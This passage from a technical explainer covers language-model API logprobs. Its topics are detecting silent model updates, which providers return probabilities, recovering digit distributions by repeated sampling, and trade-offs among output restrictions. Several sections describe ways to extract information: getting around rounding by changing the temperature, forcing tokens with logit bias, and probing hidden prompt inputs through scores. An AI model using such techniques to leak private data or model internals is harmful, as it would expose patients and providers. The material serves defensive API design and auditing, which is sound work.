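$\bar a_d$ is the average logprob of digit $d$. To judge whether $S$ is larger than noise would produce, the auditor pools the two sets of responses, splits them at random many times and recalculates $S$ each time. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the difference between the two sets is unlikely to be due to chance.

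Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on 290 altered versions of five open models, using at most 20 logprobs from a single token. It detected changes as small as one training step on a single example. Its average AUROC across all the alterations was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a method that used 100 algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with logprobs and $332 with the algebra questions.

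Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single provider, every hour for more than four months. At an ordinary threshold of 1%, hourly tests of an unchanged model would produce about 88 false alarms a year. They therefore flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. None of the four providers they asked confirmed or described a change.

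Few customers can run this test, because only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) later showed that the written tokens alone can be enough to detect a change. Its method uses prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. At a temperature of zero, the model sometimes writes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing in the output.

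Ties turned up on 78% of the 131 endpoints searched. In tests on nine open models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text scored 0.61 at the same price. The method costs more than the logprob method but works on many more APIs.

In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI confirmed one of them in its change log. On January 29, 2026, it had started sending requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

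Digit logprobs suit this kind of monitoring. A researcher who collects ratings over several months can include the same few texts in every batch and compare their ten digit logprobs. These texts should resemble the others in the study, because a provider could recognise a standard test prompt and send it to the old model. Neither test shows what changed or whether the ratings are now better or worse. If a test detects a change, the researcher has to repeat the calibration on texts with known ratings before comparing results from before and after it.

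## Deciding which probabilities an API should return

A researcher who uses digit logprobs to grade texts or detect silent updates depends on the provider to keep returning them. OpenAI and Google have stopped returning them for most of their newest models. Any company that builds a service on a model must also decide how much of the model's output to pass on to its own users.

### Which models return logprobs

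As of early December 2026, access to OpenAI's logprobs depends mainly on whether the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page describes a setting that returns up to 20 likely tokens at each position, but not every model supports it. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that the first GPT-5 models rejected requests for logprobs with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 returned them with reasoning switched off, although requests for two or more alternatives sometimes caused server errors.

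OpenAI applies a similar rule to its GPT-6 models. According to *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the logprob settings whenever reasoning is on. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra can answer without reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't. *Using GPT-6.2* rules out logprobs for both GPT-6.2 models, which the company released on November 17.

| Models | Logprobs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
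| GPT-4.1 | Yes | Output that users posted |
| GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | With reasoning off | User tests |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | With reasoning off | Implied by OpenAI's guide |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No | OpenAI's guides |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, with interruptions | User reports |
| Gemini 3 series | No | Reply on Google's forum |
| Open-weight models on the user's own computers | All logits | Full access to the model |

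Google's policy has been harder to follow. Dong's guide introduced logprobs on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, users reported that the feature had disappeared from the Gemini 2.5 series without an announcement, and one described access over almost a year as "very, very inconsistent". In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another user found that requests to the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to fail from one day to the next. The clearest answer is a reply in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, which confirmed that Google had intentionally stopped returning logprobs from the 3.X models. The user J_Kvt had got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

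Anthropic's API has historically offered no logprobs for its Claude models. For other models, access can depend on the software between the developer and the model. Microsoft lists logprobs and logit bias as unsupported for the reasoning models it hosts. AI SDK's *OpenAI*, the manual for a popular programming toolkit, describes removing logprob requests for GPT-6 and all later models, which is stricter than OpenAI's own rule. The specification in Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026) includes an optional field for logprobs, but a provider can accept the field and return no logprobs. This happened in the forum tests of GPT-5.1 to 5.4 when users set the number of alternatives without requesting logprobs in a second setting. Researchers should therefore send a real request before starting a study and check that the response contains the probabilities.

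Neither company has given a security reason for these removals. OpenAI states the restriction in its guides without explaining it. The closest Google has come to an explanation is a reply to the user LossFunctionary in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, about a newer interface that also lacks logprobs. The reply describes a simplification that gives developers the single best answer directly. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that companies fear distillation, but they are inferring this as outsiders. Both companies changed their APIs in 2024 after researchers extracted part of a model through logprobs and logit bias, but that doesn't show why they withhold logprobs from reasoning models now.

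### What repeated sampling can recover

Without logprobs, users can still send the same prompt many times and count the digits. If a digit has probability $p$, the standard error of its estimated probability after $n$ independent answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.30$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the standard error is 0.0145, or about 1.5 percentage points. For a digit with a probability of 0.001, a user needs about 3,000 answers ($\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.999$) to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

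Estimating an expected rating takes far fewer answers, because the standard error of the estimate from $n$ answers is the standard deviation of the digit distribution divided by $\sqrt{n}$. In the earlier example with 7 at 0.6, 8 at 0.3 and 6 at 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.6, so 36 answers give a standard error of 0.1 points. Some OpenAI models can return up to 128 answers to one request, which further reduces the number of requests.

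| Aim | Answers needed | Requests with 128 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the expected rating with a standard error of 0.1 | 36 | 1 |
| Estimate a probability of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.0145 | 1,000 | 8 |
| See a digit of probability 0.001 at least once, with 95% confidence | 3,000 | 24 |
| Estimate a probability of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.0001 | 100,000 | 781 |

Withholding logprobs therefore makes the probabilities of common digits more expensive to measure but doesn't hide them. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. A rating with a 1,000-token prompt and 200 tokens of reasoning and answer costs $0.004. Rating 1,000 essays once costs $4, and rating each 36 times costs $144. A university can probably afford that for a single study, but not for every essay its students write.

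When a model reasons before answering, repeated answers also show how often its reasoning leads to each digit, which a single set of logprobs can't show. Graders therefore lose less when an API stops returning logprobs for reasoning models than when it stops returning them for models that answer at once.

Counting answers works only if the server samples from the whole distribution. With the top-p setting, a server samples only from the most likely tokens, taking just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a chosen level. One user in the GPT-5.2 thread claimed that OpenAI had fixed this level at 0.98 for earlier GPT-5 models. If so, a digit with a probability of 0.001 might never appear, however many answers a user collected. A provider could deliberately use such a cut-off to hide rare digits. Removing at most 2% of the probability would shift an expected rating on a 0-to-9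 scale by no more than 0.18 points.

### Comparing the restrictions

Providers have several options between returning everything and returning only text. The table lists the main effects of each.

| Choice | Leaks it reduces | Leaks it leaves | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logprobs | Rare digits, hidden size, number format | Whatever repeated answers reveal | Exact ratings from one answer, cheap checks for updates |
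| Only the written token's logprob | Other digits in a single answer | The same digits over several answers | Expected ratings, the gap to the runner-up |
| Fewer alternatives | Traces in unlikely tokens | Changes among the likely digits | Exact averages, especially on long scales |
| Rounding | Small changes, very unlikely digits | Large changes | Fine differences in confidence |
| Noise | Small changes in a single answer | Large changes, and small ones after averaging | Sensitive checks for updates |
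| No logit bias | Attacks that push chosen tokens into view | Hidden inputs and memorised numbers | Control over which tokens a model may write |
| Query limits | Sampling, extraction of memorised numbers, copying | Whatever one answer reveals | Large studies and repeated audits |
| Approved access | Exposure to the general public | Misuse by approved users | Checks by everyone else |

If an API returns only the written token's logprob, a user can still recover the whole distribution by sampling until every digit has appeared, because each answer gives the exact probability of one digit. For three digits with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this takes 11 answers on average. If the API also allows logit bias and reports the probabilities from before the bias, a user can get all ten digits' probabilities in ten requests by forcing each digit in turn. An honest user with only one answer can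 still apply a confidence threshold, such as Dong's example of 90%, but can't use Dong's test for ambiguous cases, which compares the two most likely options.

If a provider shortens the list to the five most likely tokens, it may omit digits that a grader needs while including spaces or words that reveal something else. In the image study, much of the information about background objects was in tokens that could not answer the question. An API for ratings could therefore return only the probabilities of the ten digits. Graders could still calculate an expected rating, and observers would lose the information in the other tokens. However, a classifier can learn more easily from a fixed list of digits than from a list that changes with every answer, so the provider has to test this choice before relying on it.

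Rounding does little harm to ratings. If an API rounds each digit's probability to two decimals and the results still add up to 1, the expected rating on a 0-to-9 scale changes by at most 0.125 points. Rounding also limits how much information the output can reveal, to at most 42 bits with steps of 0.01 and 16.5 bits with steps of 0.1. An API that returns only the expected rating, rounded to one decimal, reveals at most 6.5 bits.

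If an API rounds probabilities after applying the temperature, a user can get around the rounding by changing the temperature. Suppose one digit has a probability of 0.001 and another has 0.999. Rounding to two decimal places turns the first probability into 0, but at a temperature of 2 it rises to about 0.03. An API that rounds should therefore report the probabilities at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature it uses for sampling.

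Rounding logprobs instead of probabilities preserves more information about unlikely digits, but it may not hide the model's number format. The BF16 steps of 0.0625 described earlier are wide enough to remain visible after rounding to the nearest 0.01. In *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, a user posted GPT-4.1 logprobs that looked rounded, at about −13.75, −17.50 and −19.75, and suggested that either the model's number format or deliberate obfuscation had produced them. Zhang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4.1 uses BF16 logits makes the first explanation more likely. The same user believes that OpenAI also filters out special tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities, which would make the reported total for the ten digits slightly different from the model's own.

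Adding noise does little to hide large changes. Suppose a provider adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each logprob. The expected rating in the example above then varies by only about 0.03 points, which graders would hardly notice. But a hidden note that changes the runner-up from 6 to 8 would still be obvious. The noise would mainly hide small changes, including the ones auditors look for when they test whether a provider has updated a model. Auditors could average 100 answers to reduce the noise to 0.01, but so could an attacker. A provider could prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same prompt, but users could then average over slightly different wordings.

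Removing logit bias is a better trade-off. The attacks that reconstructed complete outputs relied on it, as did Chen and Gong's method for reading logits from written tokens. OpenAI's chat interface still accepts values from −100 to 100 for models that support the setting. People who grade texts mostly need logit bias to restrict a model's answer to a digit, and a provider can instead let them list the permitted answers.

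Query limits work against attacks that need many answers, but a provider has to count answers rather than requests, since eight requests can return 1,000 answers. Limits on each account are also easy to evade by spreading queries across many accounts. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, fewer than many legitimate studies need.

### Returning a score instead of the probabilities

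OpenAI now sells some of the information that logprobs used to provide, in a processed form. OpenAI's *Decisions* describes an API that runs on GPT-6 Luna and answers questions whose possible answers the developer sets in advance. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026), OpenAI previewed the API on September 29, opened a public beta on October 6 and made it generally available on October 22. TypeSafe, Perplexity and Cloudflare offer similar models.

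The API returns three kinds of answer. A "predicate" is the probability that a condition is true, such as 0.9 that a photographed product has visible damage. A "choice" is one option from a list. A "score" places the input on an ordered scale. Judging by the description in *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), it appears to be an expected rating.

Smaller services do the same for their own users. Ocsai, a University of Denver tool that scores the originality of written responses, calculates a weighted average from OpenAI's top logprobs and returns it with a confidence value. Ocsai's *API Reference* recommends the weighted average because it is more stable than the most likely score.

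A single score is often enough. The software company Box uses the Decisions API to sort business documents and sends the less certain cases to human reviewers, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). This requires only one confidence value and a threshold. Box reported that the Decisions API was as accurate as OpenAI's ordinary API and selected routes about five times as fast, but it tested only 30 insurance certificates.

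A score alone doesn't show how the probabilities are spread. Customers can test a score or a confidence value against known answers, but without the underlying probabilities they can't tell whether an error comes from the model, the rescaling or the formula.

The processed form can also leak information. Hidden inputs that would get the same score at one decimal may get different scores at many decimals. One request to the Decisions API can include up to 400 questions about the same input. This is harmless when developers ask about their own data, but if a service let its users write the questions, they could ask about hidden text directly, and the probabilities might reveal the answers.

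### Secrecy and outside checking

The case for restricting probabilities is strongest when the data belong to someone else. A patient whose record is in a prompt gains nothing from detailed probabilities and can't undo a leak. A provider also can't predict every use of the probabilities it returns. When OpenAI first offered logprobs and logit bias together, it presumably did not expect them to reveal part of a model's weights.

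Finlayson and colleagues argue that being able to learn about a model from its outputs can also be useful, because it makes providers more transparent and accountable. A customer who can recognise a model from its logprobs doesn't have to trust the provider about which model is running. Without a test, a customer who hadn't read Together AI's change log could have missed the switch behind its Mistral 7B endpoint.

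Whether restricting logprobs harms accountability depends on how well outsiders can audit a model from its text alone. The text-only method of detecting changes is cheap, but it requires a temperature of zero, and OpenAI's newest models don't accept a custom temperature either. An auditor would have to compare how often each digit appears before and after a change. Detecting a rise in one digit's probability from 0.30 to 0.35 at three standard errors takes about 1,600 answers from each period. Withholding both logprobs and temperature control therefore hinders outside checks much more than withholding logprobs alone.

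A provider could limit this drawback by giving logprobs to approved auditors. OpenAI already restricts some specialised models in this way. In October 2026 it released GPT-6 Rosalind to approved life sciences organisations, and its Daybreak Red programme gives approved security researchers models for authorised hacking tests. However, the provider would choose its own auditors and could give them a different model from the one it sells. Auditors would need to send the same prompts through an ordinary account and check that the digits appear as often as the logprobs predict.

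For models that answer without reasoning, the case for returning the ten digits' logprobs to developers is fairly strong. Ten digits can't reveal the hidden size, and the number format is a minor secret. The greater danger is exposing hidden inputs, but the developer usually knows what the prompt contains, while the provider doesn't. Developers should therefore be able to see the probabilities, but should pass on to their users only what those users need. A provider that withdraws the feature should announce the date in advance, because a sudden change can ruin a half-finished study.

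### A procedure for a service that needs one digit

Take again the clinic whose software rates the clarity of letters from 0 to 9. Suppose people outside the clinic can submit letters, the prompt may include a patient's record, and users need only the digit. The clinic can decide what to return as follows.

1. Remove the record from the prompt unless the rating depends on it. This prevents more leakage than any restriction on the output.
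2. Return the most likely digit, without probabilities. Sampling would let users estimate the distribution by submitting a letter repeatedly.
3. Store each rating and return the same one if the letter comes back. Users could still get new ratings by changing a word, so limit the total number of ratings for each patient's record as well as for each account.
4. Add detail only for a specific need. If users have to rank letters with the same digit, return the expected rating to one decimal. If they need to know which ratings are doubtful, calculate a "please check" label on the server, with a threshold chosen on letters that people have already rated.
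5. Test the exact output with invented records, using the leakage audit described earlier. Before the test, decide how much extra leakage is acceptable compared with the digit alone. If the output exceeds that limit, go back to the digit. If the digit itself reveals too much, the record can't stay in the prompt.
6. Keep the ten probabilities and their total before rescaling in a private log, with limited access and a deletion date. The clinic needs them to check calibration, and a few fixed letters without patient data can show whether the model has changed.
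7. Let outside auditors see the full digit distributions for invented records. Have them submit the same letters through the public service too, to confirm that both use the same model.
8. Prepare for the provider to withdraw logprobs. The clinic could switch to an open-weight model or collect about 36 answers per letter, returning only the most common digit. Either change can shift the ratings, so it should rerun the calibration and leakage tests before it switches.
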